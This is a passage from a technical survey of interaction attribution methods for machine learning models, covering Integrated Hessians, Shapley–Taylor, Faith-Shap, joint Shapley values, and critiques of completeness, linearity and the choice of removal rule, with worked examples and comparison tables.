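- Self-completeness: if feature i has no interaction with any other, Γ_ii equals IG_i.
- Interaction symmetry: Γ_ij = Γ_ji if the second derivatives are continuous.
- Interaction sensitivity: if only features i and j differ from the baseline, Γ_ii + Γ_jj + 2Γ_ij equals the whole change in output, and all other scores are zero.

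Linearity, equal treatment of interchangeable features, and implementation invariance carry over from integrated gradients. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. Janizek and colleagues write that the choice between completeness and the recursive axiom "seems subjective".

None of these properties prevents a pure interaction from contributing to the single-feature scores. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), each feature gets 1/4 and the pair gets 1/2, the same as under the serial Shapley value. Interaction sensitivity holds because it only constrains the sum.

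The loss can be larger in models with a threshold. Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z). For example, the value function of max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) is also the AND of two features. Applying integrated gradients twice gives each feature 0.327 and the pair only 0.347, although the output is zero unless both features are present.

ReLU networks also cause a problem for the formula. They are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. For the threshold model, the second-derivative terms therefore vanish, so the pair scores zero and each feature scores 0.153, which breaks completeness. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation whose parameter β controls how sharply it bends. The network needs no retraining. For a one-layer network, they prove that the number of points needed to reach a given accuracy grows at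 most with β², so a closer approximation to ReLU can require more computation.

In one experiment, two sentiment models classified the sentence "this movie was not bad". The language model DistilBERT rated it positive with 98.2% confidence. The interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive, even though "bad" itself had a negative score. A smaller convolutional network rated the sentence negative with 97.6% confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

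Janizek and colleagues also trained a network on a sum of 20 pair functions of ten features. They removed the pairs that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how fast its error rose. According to the text, Integrated Hessians did better than all existing methods on all five types of pair function, but a figure caption makes an exception for the sampled Shapley interaction index, which is much slower to compute. With 500 features, that index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs. The true function has no synergies larger than pairs, so the test doesn't measure how well the methods divide larger synergies.

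### Why monomials determine a gradient-based method

Integrated Hessians is easy to compute for monomials, which are products of powers such as x₁²x₂. With a nonzero baseline, each x_i becomes x_i − x′_i. Write m_i for the exponent of feature i and m for the sum of all exponents. Integrated gradients gives feature i the fraction m_i/m of the monomial. The result is the same monomial times a constant, so a second application multiplies it by another such fraction:

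- score of feature i = m_i²/m² times the monomial
- score of the pair {i, j} = 2m_i m_j/m² times the monomial

As with the serial Shapley value, these are the probabilities of two random draws with replacement, but the draws are from the m factors of the monomial instead of from its features. *Distributing Synergy Functions* extends the method to order ℓ by applying integrated gradients ℓ times, which corresponds to ℓ draws.

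If a method is linear and satisfies a continuity condition, its scores on monomials determine its scores on a much larger class of models. The Taylor approximations of a model f around the baseline are weighted sums of monomials, so linearity gives their scores from the scores on monomials. The continuity condition requires the scores of these approximations to converge to the scores of f as their degree rises, so the limit gives the scores of f. Two such methods that agree on every monomial therefore agree on every model the condition covers.

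The condition as stated is too broad because it applies to all real-analytic functions. These functions equal their Taylor series near each point, but the series around the baseline may not converge at the input. For 1/(1 + x²) with baseline 0 and input 2, the Taylor approximations give 1, −3, 13, −51 and so on. A complete index gives each approximation scores that sum to its value minus the baseline value of 1, so the scores cannot converge. The sigmoid function, which many networks use, has the same problem because its series around 0 converges only for inputs between −π and π.

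The argument works under a different continuity condition, which requires that if a sequence of models converges to f uniformly on the box, together with its first and second derivatives, then the models' scores converge to those of f. Polynomials can approximate every twice continuously differentiable function in this way, even when its Taylor series does not. Integrated gradients and Integrated Hessians both satisfy this condition, so their scores on monomials determine their scores on all such functions.

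### Sending large synergies to the largest sets

*Distributing Synergy Functions* also describes an augmented version of Integrated Hessians, which first assigns every synergy of at most ℓ features in full to its own set, then applies the repeated method to the rest. The pair in x₁²x₂ now gets the full 1, but single features still receive part of every synergy of more than ℓ features.

The sum-of-powers method avoids this too. Sets with fewer than ℓ features get only their own synergies, as under Shapley–Taylor. A larger monomial goes entirely to sets of size ℓ. Integrated gradients first gives each feature its fraction m_i/m, and the method then divides that fraction equally among all the ℓ-member sets in the monomial that contain the feature. For a monomial with t features, a set S of size ℓ receives

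[the sum of m_i over all i in S] / [m · (t − 1 choose ℓ − 1)]

times the monomial. At order 2, this is the same construction as the meta-attributions of Baniecki and colleagues, starting from integrated gradients and with absent features at their baselines.

The table gives the order-2 scores for two monomials, with every input equal to 1 and every baseline equal to 0.

| Method | x₁²x₂: features 1 and 2; pair | x₁²x₂x₃: features 1, 2 and 3 | x₁²x₂x₃: pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} |
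|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 4/9, 1/9; 4/9 | 1/4, 1/16, 1/16 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 |
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 0, 0; 1 | 1/4, 1/16, 1/16 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 |
| Sum of powers | 0, 0; 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3/8, 3/8, 1/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0, 0; 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The last two rows show that the interaction distribution axiom no longer determines a unique index. The sum-of-powers method satisfies it along with linearity, dummy, symmetry and completeness, again with the axioms applied to f, but gives different scores from Shapley–Taylor. The proof for Shapley–Taylor used symmetry to give all pairs in an AND equal scores. That step fails for x₁²x₂x₃ because its features are not interchangeable.

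The sum-of-powers method therefore adds a second choice. Choosing between Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap means deciding which sets receive a large synergy, and now one must also decide whether the synergy's exponents should affect how it is divided. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any one method is best and would choose according to the application.

### Units, paths and baselines

The case for using exponents to divide credit is strongest when the exponents differ greatly. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both inputs equal to 2, the Shapley value divides the output of 2¹⁰¹ equally between the two features, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to feature 1. *Distributing Synergy Functions* calls the equal division unsophisticated and intuitively incorrect.

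But the exponents depend on how the dataset represents a feature. Suppose a model computes the price of a square plot as side² times the price per square metre, with a baseline of zero for both features. Integrated gradients attributes 2/3 of the price to the side length. If the dataset contains the area instead, the model multiplies area by price per square metre, and each feature gets 1/2 for the same plot. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2 in both cases because it only evaluates the model with each feature at its baseline or actual value. Changing the units from metres to feet doesn't affect either method's attributions.

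Storing the area has the same effect as changing the path. If feature 2 moves as t² while feature 1 moves as t, a path method divides x₁²x₂ equally between the two features. Sarpong and Commey treat the path as one of the modelling choices behind an attribution. They list alternatives to the straight line, including paths that adapt to the model, paths that pass through blurred versions of an image, and paths that come from a generative model.

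The baseline affects both the synergies and their division. For x₁²x₂ at the input (2, 1), the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) both give an output of 0, so the total to explain is 4 in each case. From (0, 0), the whole 4 is a synergy of the pair, and integrated gradients gives 8/3 to feature 1 and 4/3 to feature 2. Around (1, 0), the model is

x₂ + 2(x₁ − 1)x₂ + (x₁ − 1)²x₂

Feature 2 now has a synergy of 1 on its own, and the pair has a synergy of 3. Integrated gradients gives 5/3 to feature 1 and 7/3 to feature 2, which reverses their ranking.

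The uniqueness theorem holds for each baseline separately, so it does not help in choosing one. In cost sharing, the baseline has a clear meaning because an agent who demands nothing does not take part. *Distributing Synergy Functions* notes that some models may have no input that represents absence, and that these methods may not suit such models. Janizek and colleagues average over baselines drawn from the training data. This avoids relying on one arbitrary baseline, but the scores then mix different decompositions of the same model.

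### Small steps instead of gradients

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) uses synergy functions to explain the change between two inputs, such as a rejected loan application and a version the model would accept. It divides each feature's move into m steps and treats every step as a player. The Shapley value divides each synergy among the steps, and each feature receives the sum of its own steps' shares.

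If the features in x₁x₂² each move from 0 to 1 in m steps, feature 1 receives (2m + 1)/(6m). This equals the Shapley value of 1/2 for one step, falls to 5/12 for two steps, and approaches the integrated-gradients value of 1/3 as m grows. The number of steps controls how much the intermediate outputs count. The method needs no gradients, and for a synergy of k features it uses (m + 1)^k outputs instead of examining all 2^(km) sets of steps.

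The method gives its final scores to single features, so it isn't an interaction index. For smooth models, each feature's total approaches its integrated-gradients score, because integrated gradients is linear. Unlike integrated gradients, the method also shows how much of that score comes from each synergy.

In a heart disease example, a synergy of three features was worth 0.0103. Equal division gave cholesterol 0.0034, while the stepwise method gave it −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive score a sign error. Equal division always gives members of a synergy the same sign, so it cannot show that one feature's movement reduces a joint effect along the path. But the negative score is correct only if one accepts the straight path. Their convergence theorem also does not apply to the model used here, which was a set of decision trees.

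Their synthetic test has a similar limitation. It uses the Aumann–Shapley division as the ground truth, so a method that converges to that division will necessarily score best. On 138 loan decisions, the stepwise and equal divisions ranked the features differently in 12.3% of cases, but this doesn't show which ranking is more accurate. A test on handwritten digits used a separate criterion, how quickly the model recognised a "1" as a "7" when pixels were changed in order of their scores. On a single pair of images, the stepwise method scored 0.8928 and equal division 0.8916, too small a difference to favour either.

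## Objections to completeness, linearity and the value function

The complete indices differ in how they assign large joint effects, but most of them share completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, and most use only the outputs recorded in v. Critics of feature attribution have objected to each of these premises, usually when discussing single-feature scores. Some of their objections are weaker when sets of features also receive scores, and a few are more serious.

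### Completeness and the meaning of a score

Completeness comes from cost sharing, where a group of agents must together pay the whole cost of a service. *Distributing Synergy Functions* argues that in machine learning the axiom also gives the scores meaning. If the scores account for the entire change from the baseline output, a pair's score of 0.4 means that its interaction changed the output by 0.4.

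This argument needs more than completeness. Multiplying all the scores by a suitable factor makes them complete, unless they sum to zero. For "not good", the scores of the Shapley interaction index sum to −1.6 instead of −0.5. Multiplying by 0.3125 makes them complete, but it changes the pair's score from −1.1 to −0.34, which is neither the joint effect of the two words nor the change in either word's Shapley value. The scores' meaning has to come from the other axioms, and indices that satisfy completeness still differ in what their scores mean, as with the pairs in the majority game.

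The alternative is to treat an interaction as a difference between effects, as the recursive axiom does. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) likewise defines interaction indices as averages of discrete derivatives, with no condition on their sum. Completeness adds a condition that lets a reader who sees only the five largest scores work out what all the others add up to.

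The total also depends on a comparison that the user may not care about. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) read a Shapley explanation as explaining why the output is f(x) rather than the average output. They point out that the model may not give the average output for any input. If a classifier outputs only 0 or 1 and averages 0.3, the scores for a positive decision sum to 0.7, the gap between the actual output of 1 and an average that the model never outputs. Interaction scores have the same problem, because every complete index divides the same total.

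Kumar and colleagues also object to dividing an outcome at all. They borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings if they have at least one of two mutations and develop at certain temperatures. To explain why a beetle with both mutations has longer wings than a normal one, people prefer to cite the temperature, since the long wings would have grown even if one of the mutations had been missing. The game has value 1 when the temperature and at least one mutation are present, and the Shapley value gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation.

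However, completeness does not require this division. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule called the egalitarian least core. A group of features has a shortfall when its members' scores sum to less than the group's output. Among complete divisions, the rule selects the one that makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, and breaks ties by taking the smallest sum of squared scores. In the beetle game, the only division without any shortfall gives 1 to the temperature and 0 to both mutations. Li and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies completeness, equal treatment and the dummy axiom, but not linearity, which is the axiom that makes the Shapley value credit the mutations.

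Interaction scores show the beetle's dependence on temperature only indirectly. At order 2, Shapley–Taylor gives each single feature 0, each pair of the temperature and a mutation 2/3, and the pair of mutations −1/3. Faith-Shap gives 1/6, 1/2 and −1/2 respectively. Neither index scores the temperature alone higher than a mutation alone. To see the dependence, a reader has to remove every score that involves a feature and add up the rest. With Faith-Shap, the sum is −1/6 without the temperature and 5/6 without one mutation, fairly close to the true outputs of 0 and 1.

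### Linearity

Kumar and colleagues argue that the sum of two games has no particular meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient". But they also give a good argument for additivity, which is that without it, a rule could divide the total equally among all features that are not dummies. For the model 5x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, both features would then score 3. They accept that some such axiom seems necessary for scores to be informative about additive models.

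When sets receive scores, exactness can serve this purpose instead, since it requires scores of 5 and 1 here without comparing any two games. Linearity is still needed above order ℓ, because the other axioms relate the scores in different games only when one game is the other with its features renamed. For example, a rule that uses Shapley–Taylor for monotone games and Faith-Shap for all others satisfies dummy, symmetry, completeness and exactness. In the majority game, it gives each pair 1/3. If the output with all three features drops from 1 to 0.999, the game is no longer monotone, and each pair's score falls to −0.0005. Without linearity, some other condition is needed to exclude such rules.

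Kumar and colleagues' other example is a product of d independent features, each with an average of zero. Removing any feature by averaging makes the output zero, so v is f(x) times the AND of all d features. Every feature receives f(x)/d, even if one has a value of 100 and another 0.01. Symmetry and completeness alone force equal scores in an AND, although Kumar and colleagues present this as a problem with additivity. The objection no longer applies when ℓ is at least d, because an exact index then assigns the whole product to the full set. When d is greater than ℓ, sets of the same size again receive equal scores.

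Li and colleagues make a newer, ranking-based case against linearity. They add features one at a time, starting with the highest score, and sum the outputs after each addition. The best ranking maximizes this sum, called the inclusion AUC. They prove that with three or more features, one can always change a game so that every Shapley value stays the same but the best ranking falls into a different group of rankings.

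One objection to linearity is the size of the null space, the set of games where a linear rule gives every feature zero. With ten features, the value function v has 1,024 outputs and the Shapley value has ten scores, so the null space has 1,014 dimensions. At order 2, a complete and exact index has 55 scores, which leaves 969 dimensions. At order 10, only constant games remain. The objection therefore also applies to indices that score sets of features, and it weakens slowly as the order ℓ rises.

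Dropping linearity would not remove the problem, because any continuous rule that reduces 1,024 numbers to ten must give the same scores to many different games. Linearity only adds that if a change to one game leaves its scores the same, the same change to any other game does too.

In a second example from Li and colleagues, the Shapley ranking is the best possible in each of two four-feature games. When the games are added, the Shapley ranking of the sum is the worst of all 24 possible rankings, with an inclusion AUC of −30, while the best ranking reaches 0. Li and colleagues found these games by random search, so the example shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens with trained models. A nonlinear rule could rank the sum differently, but it would not necessarily do better.

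Li and colleagues propose a replacement that still uses a best additive fit but measures the errors differently. Squared errors give a linear rule, and other powers generally give nonlinear ones. Their rules also drop completeness, which they regard as a normalisation step that is often redundant when only the ranking matters. For interaction scores, completeness is more than a normalisation step. In the AND of three features, Shapley–Taylor gives single features zero, while the Shapley interaction index, which does not satisfy completeness, gives them 1/3, and no rescaling turns one set of scores into the other.

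*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) keeps linearity but calls completeness and the dummy axiom overly restrictive. Its method first assigns scores to simple models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then adds these models together to approximate the model of interest. The paper shows that under linearity and a continuity condition, each score is a weighted integral of the model's outputs, with weights that can be negative. The choice of weights remains open, so linearity alone does little to determine the scores.

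The case against the other two axioms is that, together with linearity, they produce scores close to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline. But the bound on the difference is zero only for a linear model, and it grows with curvature and can become large. Smooth models need curvature to have interactions, so we can conclude little from this result about the models for which interaction scores matter most.

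### What the dummy axiom leaves out

Most critics accept that a feature that never changes v should get zero, and their usual complaint is that the axiom covers too few cases. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a feature irrelevant to a prediction can have a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant feature has a value of zero. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the others take. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives similar examples for regression models, including continuous ones.

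For example, suppose two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −2 if x₂ = 0 and 2 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. If absent features are averaged out, the value function v is 0.5 with no features, 1 with feature 1 alone, 1.5 with feature 2 alone and 1 with both. The Shapley values are nonetheless 0 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2.

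Scoring sets of features fixes this example. The Möbius coefficients are 0.5 for feature 1, 1 for feature 2 and −1 for the pair. Once feature 1 is present, adding feature 2 contributes 1 − 1 = 0, a logical fact that could not be read from the Shapley values. This works because the pair has its own score. When larger joint effects must be divided among the scores of smaller sets, the same kind of cancellation can occur again.

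### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer about a model's behaviour near an input from its attributions. Their theorems cover every method that is complete and linear, in a weaker sense of linearity than usual. It requires only that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature receives the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP (Shapley values applied to model predictions) both meet these conditions.

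The user has two hypotheses about how the output depends on feature j within some interval around its current value. For example, the output might rise with the feature or fall. The main theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the interval, and the baseline distribution gives some probability to nearby values outside it.
- The class of possible models includes functions that follow either hypothesis inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Sufficiently large ReLU networks meet this condition for piecewise linear hypotheses.

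A test is any rule that uses the attributions to choose between the hypotheses, possibly with some randomness. Its specificity is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, taken over all models where that hypothesis holds. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly choosing the second. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and always choosing the second hypothesis achieves 0 and 1. "No better than random guessing" therefore means no test based on the attributions has a better worst-case guarantee than a test that ignores them. It does not mean users will be wrong about half the models they meet in practice.

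One feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The first model outputs x. The second model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1/2, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, but a small increase from the input raises the first output and lowers the second. In general, one can change a function outside a small interval around the input until the score takes any chosen value. Linearity extends the construction to many features by adding such functions together.

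Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two tasks. The first is recourse, which they define as deciding whether raising or lowering a feature gives the higher average output. The second is finding spurious features, which requires deciding whether the output responds to a feature at all. They prove that the gradient detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, which complete and linear methods are not guaranteed to do.

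For models of the form axⁿ − x whose coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at the input between 25% and 50% of the time, under a condition on the baseline.

In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The paper recommends testing the model directly. It estimates that, for ten features and a model whose output cannot change too quickly, about 20,000 runs could detect a change of more than 1% in the output with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

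The theorem and its more general version, which covers several features at once, both assume one score per feature rather than interaction scores. But the argument extends to every index here that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. The models in the proof are sums of one-feature functions, so under these axioms every pair and larger set gets a score of zero, and each single feature gets the same score as before. The result therefore holds for every ℓ up to n.

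Inferences about joint effects can fail in the same way. Let h be the second function above, which rises to 2 and falls back to 1. At (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the models x₁x₂ and h(x₁)x₂ both have the AND of two features as their value function, so an exact index gives the pair a score of 1 in each. But a small increase in x₁ strengthens the effect of x₂ in the first model and weakens it in the second.

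Li and colleagues attribute this negative result to the null space that linearity creates. However, if v averages over absent features independently of the known ones, the two models in the proof have the same value function up to a constant. The egalitarian least core, or any other rule that ignores constants, would therefore also give them identical scores.

Defenders of completeness can reply that the scores are meant to explain how the model's output changes from the baseline to the input, not to predict the effects of small changes around the input. Bilodeau and colleagues partly agree, because they trace the failure to a mismatch between what completeness requires and what users want to know. Sarpong and Commey summarise Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem doesn't show this, and SHAP and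 integrated gradients satisfy both of its axioms.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" describes a ranking in this result, so it isn't an argument against requiring scores to sum to the change in output.

### Interactions created by the removal rule

Bordt and von Luxburg used an example with correlated features to show that the choice of v can create an interaction in the model x₁ + x₂, which has none. In a version with binary features, each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the two are equal 80% of the time, and the input is (1, 1). Interventional removal does not use the known feature, so the absent one keeps its expected value of 0.5. Conditional removal predicts the absent feature from the known one, which raises its expected value to 0.8.

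*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses a third rule, based on a causal model of how the data arise. The rule sets the features in S to their actual values and lets the effects spread to the other features. The last row of the table assumes that feature 1 causes feature 2.

| Removal rule | v with neither, feature 1, feature 2, both | Coefficient of feature 1, feature 2, the pair |
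|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Conditional | 1, 1.8, 1.8, 2 | 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 |
| Causal, feature 1 causes feature 2 | 1, 1.8, 1.5, 2 | 0.8, 0.5, −0.3 |

At order 2, every exact index gives these coefficients. The −0.6 means that the two features carry overlapping information, even though the model only adds them. No index can correct this, because an index only distributes the values of v, which the removal rule determines. The Shapley values are the same in the first two rows, at 0.5 for each feature. At the input (1, 0), the conditional rule gives the pair a coefficient of 0, so the apparent interaction also depends on whether the two values agree.

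The removal rule matters even when features are independent. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) uses the parity of three features, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, averaging out any of them leaves an expected output of 1/2. At the input (1, 1, 1), the triple is therefore the only nonempty set with a nonzero coefficient, which is 1/2. The Shapley interaction index then assigns 1/4 to every pair. If removed features are instead set to a fixed baseline of (0, 0, 0), the coefficients are 1 for each single feature, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple.

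Conditional removal also limits what the dummy axiom can guarantee. If the features are correlated as before but the model outputs x₂ and ignores x₁, knowing feature 1 still helps to predict the output, so feature 1 is not a dummy in v. The coefficients are 0.3 for feature 1, 0.5 for feature 2 and −0.3 for the pair. Kumar and colleagues describe a debate about such indirect influence. Some researchers welcome it because it can reveal that one feature is a proxy for another, such as an address for race. Others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that the model does not use. The second view seems stronger for pairs, since a reader would naturally take −0.3 to mean that the model combines the two features.

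Interventional removal avoids this problem but can run the model on inputs that never occur. Suppose the two features are binary and always equal. The models x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁x₂ give the same output on all real data. With the input (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), each feature has a Shapley value of 1 in both models, but the pair's coefficient is 0 in the first and 2 in the second. This difference comes entirely from the models' outputs on the impossible inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Kumar and colleagues cite work in which researchers exploited such inputs to make a discriminatory model look fair.

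Duplicated features are a further problem for conditional removal. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy C of feature B changes the Shapley values of the original features, even though the predictions stay the same. Take the product of two independent features A and B that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, at the input (1, 1). Without the copy, v is the AND of A and B, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. With the copy, v is the beetle game, with A as the temperature and B and C as the mutations. A's Shapley value rises to 2/3 and B's falls to 1/6. At order 2, the score of the pair {A, B} falls from 1 to 2/3 under Shapley–Taylor and to 1/2 under Faith-Shap. At order 3 it returns to 1 under both, because the copy does not change the pair's Möbius coefficient.

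## Choosing an index by the question it answers

Even with the value function fixed, the choice of index can change both the size and the sign of the scores. The table lists the order-2 scores of five indices, first for each single feature and then for each pair.

| Index | AND of three | Majority of three | AND of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 0 | 1/4, 1/3 |
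| n-Shapley values | −1/6, 1/2 | 1/3, 0 | −1/4, 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6, 1/2 | 1/3, 0 | −1/5, 3/10 |
| Serial Shapley value | 1/9, 2/9 | 5/18, 1/18 | 1/16, 1/8 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/3 | 0, 1/6 |

All five indices give positive scores to the pairs in an AND, but their scores for single features differ, ranging from −1/6 to 1/3 in the AND of three features. The n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap differ only when there are four features.

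Supporters of an index usually argue that it is the only one to satisfy certain axioms, or that it gives the right scores in simple examples. Another way to choose is to start from what the user wants to know.

### What a uniqueness theorem proves

Each uniqueness theorem shows that anyone who accepts linearity, dummy, symmetry and some further conditions must use one particular index. The proofs are valid, so the case for each index depends on how well justified its further conditions are. Tsai and colleagues argue for faithfulness partly by elimination, calling the recursive and interaction distribution axioms less natural than Shapley's own. Even if they are right, this is no evidence for faithfulness, because many other complete indices remain.

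Counting axioms doesn't help choose an index either. Tsai and colleagues compare five indices on eight conditions. The Shapley interaction index meets four, while the Banzhaf interaction index, Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf meet five each. *Distributing Synergy Functions* lists 16 axioms from the literature besides completeness, linearity and dummy, and notes that no method satisfies them all.

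Uniqueness is also easy to obtain. A linear index's scores on ANDs determine it completely, so one can turn any table of those scores into an axiom and prove that only one linear index satisfies it. *Distributing Synergy Functions* proves uniqueness this way for the serial Shapley value, under the name Recursive Shapley, even though that index assigns half of a pure two-feature interaction to single features.

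### Joint Shapley values

The usual uniqueness arguments also assume that Shapley's axioms extend to sets in only one way. *Joint Shapley values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) extends them differently, by treating each set as a unit. Under its joint null axiom, a set scores zero if adding all its members at once never changes the output. The dummy axiom instead gives zero to every set that contains an irrelevant feature.

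Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. Adding both features to the empty set leaves the output at 0, so the pair's joint score is 0. Its discrete derivative is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, because each feature cancels the other's effect. The joint score measures what the two features contribute together, while the derivative measures how each feature changes the other's effect.

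Harris and colleagues keep linearity, completeness and invariance under renaming, and add a joint symmetry axiom. It gives two sets equal scores if they add the same amount to every context that contains members of neither, and add nothing to any context that contains a member of the other. Exactly one index satisfies these five axioms at each order ℓ:

J_T(v) = the sum, over all sets S that share no member with T, of q(s) · [v(S ∪ T) − v(S)]

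The weights q(s) come from a process in which features can arrive in groups. Each step draws the next group at random from all non-empty sets of at most ℓ remaining features. With three features and ℓ = 2, there are six possible first groups, so q(0) = 1/6. After one particular feature arrives first, three groups are possible, so q(1) = 1/6 · 1/3 = 1/18. The probability that a particular pair is present before the last feature arrives is q(2) = 1/6 + 2 · 1/18 = 5/18.

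In the majority game, a single feature changes the output only when exactly one other feature is present, so it scores 2 · 1/18 = 1/9. Adding a pair always completes a majority, so each pair scores 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9. In the AND of three, each single feature scores 5/18 and each pair only 1/18, because a pair completes the AND only if the third feature is already present. The Shapley–Taylor scores are the same in both games, so they are less useful to a user of the fraud filter who wants to know whether two warning signs are enough.

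Joint scores do not measure interaction, though. In the additive game where each of three features contributes 1/3, each pair has a joint score of 4/27 even though the features don't interact. Irrelevant features also dilute the score of a relevant one. If only feature 1 affects the output and contributes 1, its individual score is 5/9, and each pair that contains it scores 2/9.

Uniqueness again depends on one strong axiom, joint symmetry. With three features and ℓ = 2, the other four joint axioms leave two weights free, as many as the usual extension of Shapley's axioms does. Joint symmetry fixes both by requiring the weight to depend on the size of the context but not on the size of the arriving group. Someone who sees no reason to weight a feature and a pair equally can reject this axiom.

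Harris and colleagues compared their values with Shapley–Taylor on a random forest trained on Boston house prices, averaging the absolute scores over the dataset. At order 2, the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents were the top two single features under both methods. As a pair, these two features had the third-highest joint score, 0.30, but only the 16th-highest Shapley–Taylor score among the interactions. Both results can be correct, since two important features can have a large combined effect without interacting much.

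Harris and colleagues' film-review example is less convincing. In "aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", "disappointed" has a negative joint score and the pair of "won't" and "disappointed" has a positive one, which they interpret as negation. But "won't" alone scores 0.00006 and "disappointed" −0.00002, so the pair could score above zero even if the model only added the two effects.

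### Examples and expected scores

An example can support an index only if people agree beforehand on the correct scores. For models of order at most ℓ, the Möbius coefficients are a natural choice. The serial value can differ from them, which counts against it. n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all match them exactly, so these models give no reason to prefer one of the three over the others.

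When a model has joint effects among more features than the explanation can represent, the expected scores usually depend on the disputed condition. Dhamdhere and colleagues' model with a cross term and Tsai and colleagues' eleven-person game are two examples.

Harris and colleagues use the cross-term model, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c · x₁x₂x₃, with c = −2 to support their index. Each feature adds 1 to the output unless the other two are already present, in which case it subtracts 1. At order 2, these two situations each have a joint weight of 5/18, so a single feature scores 0. Harris and colleagues consider this correct because the feature contributes nothing in expectation. Shapley–Taylor gives 1, the feature's effect when it is alone, and the Shapley value gives 1/3, its average effect when features arrive one at a time. The example does not establish which of these a user should want.

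The examples in each paper mostly favour the index it proposes. They still show how an index behaves, and a surprising score is a good reason to examine the axiom behind it.

### From the question to the index

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best, because different combinations of axioms uniquely determine different methods. They point out that cost-sharing researchers already study several rules, each with its own strengths.

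Questions about the same two features can have different correct answers, as the next table shows for features 1 and 2. This is a better argument for this conclusion than the number of uniqueness theorems, which is weak evidence. For example, the complete and recursive index for pairs is the only one that satisfies its axioms, but its scores are so large that it is useless in practice.

| Question | Index | AND of three | Majority of three |
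|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the presence of one change the other's Shapley value? | Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | 0 |
| What is their joint effect when feature 3 is absent? | Möbius coefficient | 0 | 1 |
| What is their joint effect when feature 3 is present? | Co-Möbius transform | 1 | −1 |
| How much of the output do they bring by arriving together? | Joint Shapley value | 1/18 | 2/9 |
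| Which pair score gives the best predictions for partial inputs? | Faith-Shap | 1/2 | 0 |
| What part of the output belongs to their interaction? | Any complete interaction index | 2/9, 1/3 or 1/2 | 0, 1/18 or 1/3 |

The last question leaves more than one possible index, because dividing an output also requires deciding what a single feature's score should mean. Shapley–Taylor suits a user who wants that score to show the feature's effect on its own and to stay the same when the order rises above 2. A user who already has Shapley values and wants to break them down can use any complete index that satisfies linearity, dummy and symmetry, and has to choose among these on other grounds.

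To find strong interactions among exactly ℓ features, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest methods such as Shapley–Taylor, which assign the joint effects of larger sets to sets of size ℓ. To emphasise interactions of every size up to ℓ, they prefer methods that apply an attribution repeatedly. However, a search for strong pairs with Shapley–Taylor can return fragments of larger interactions.

Prediction is easier to evaluate because the scores give a predicted output for every partial input. The next table shows the average squared error of these predictions, weighted by the Shapley regression weights and excluding the empty and full sets. The last row uses Shapley values with no pair scores.

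| Scores added up | AND of three | AND of ten | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| n-Shapley values | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
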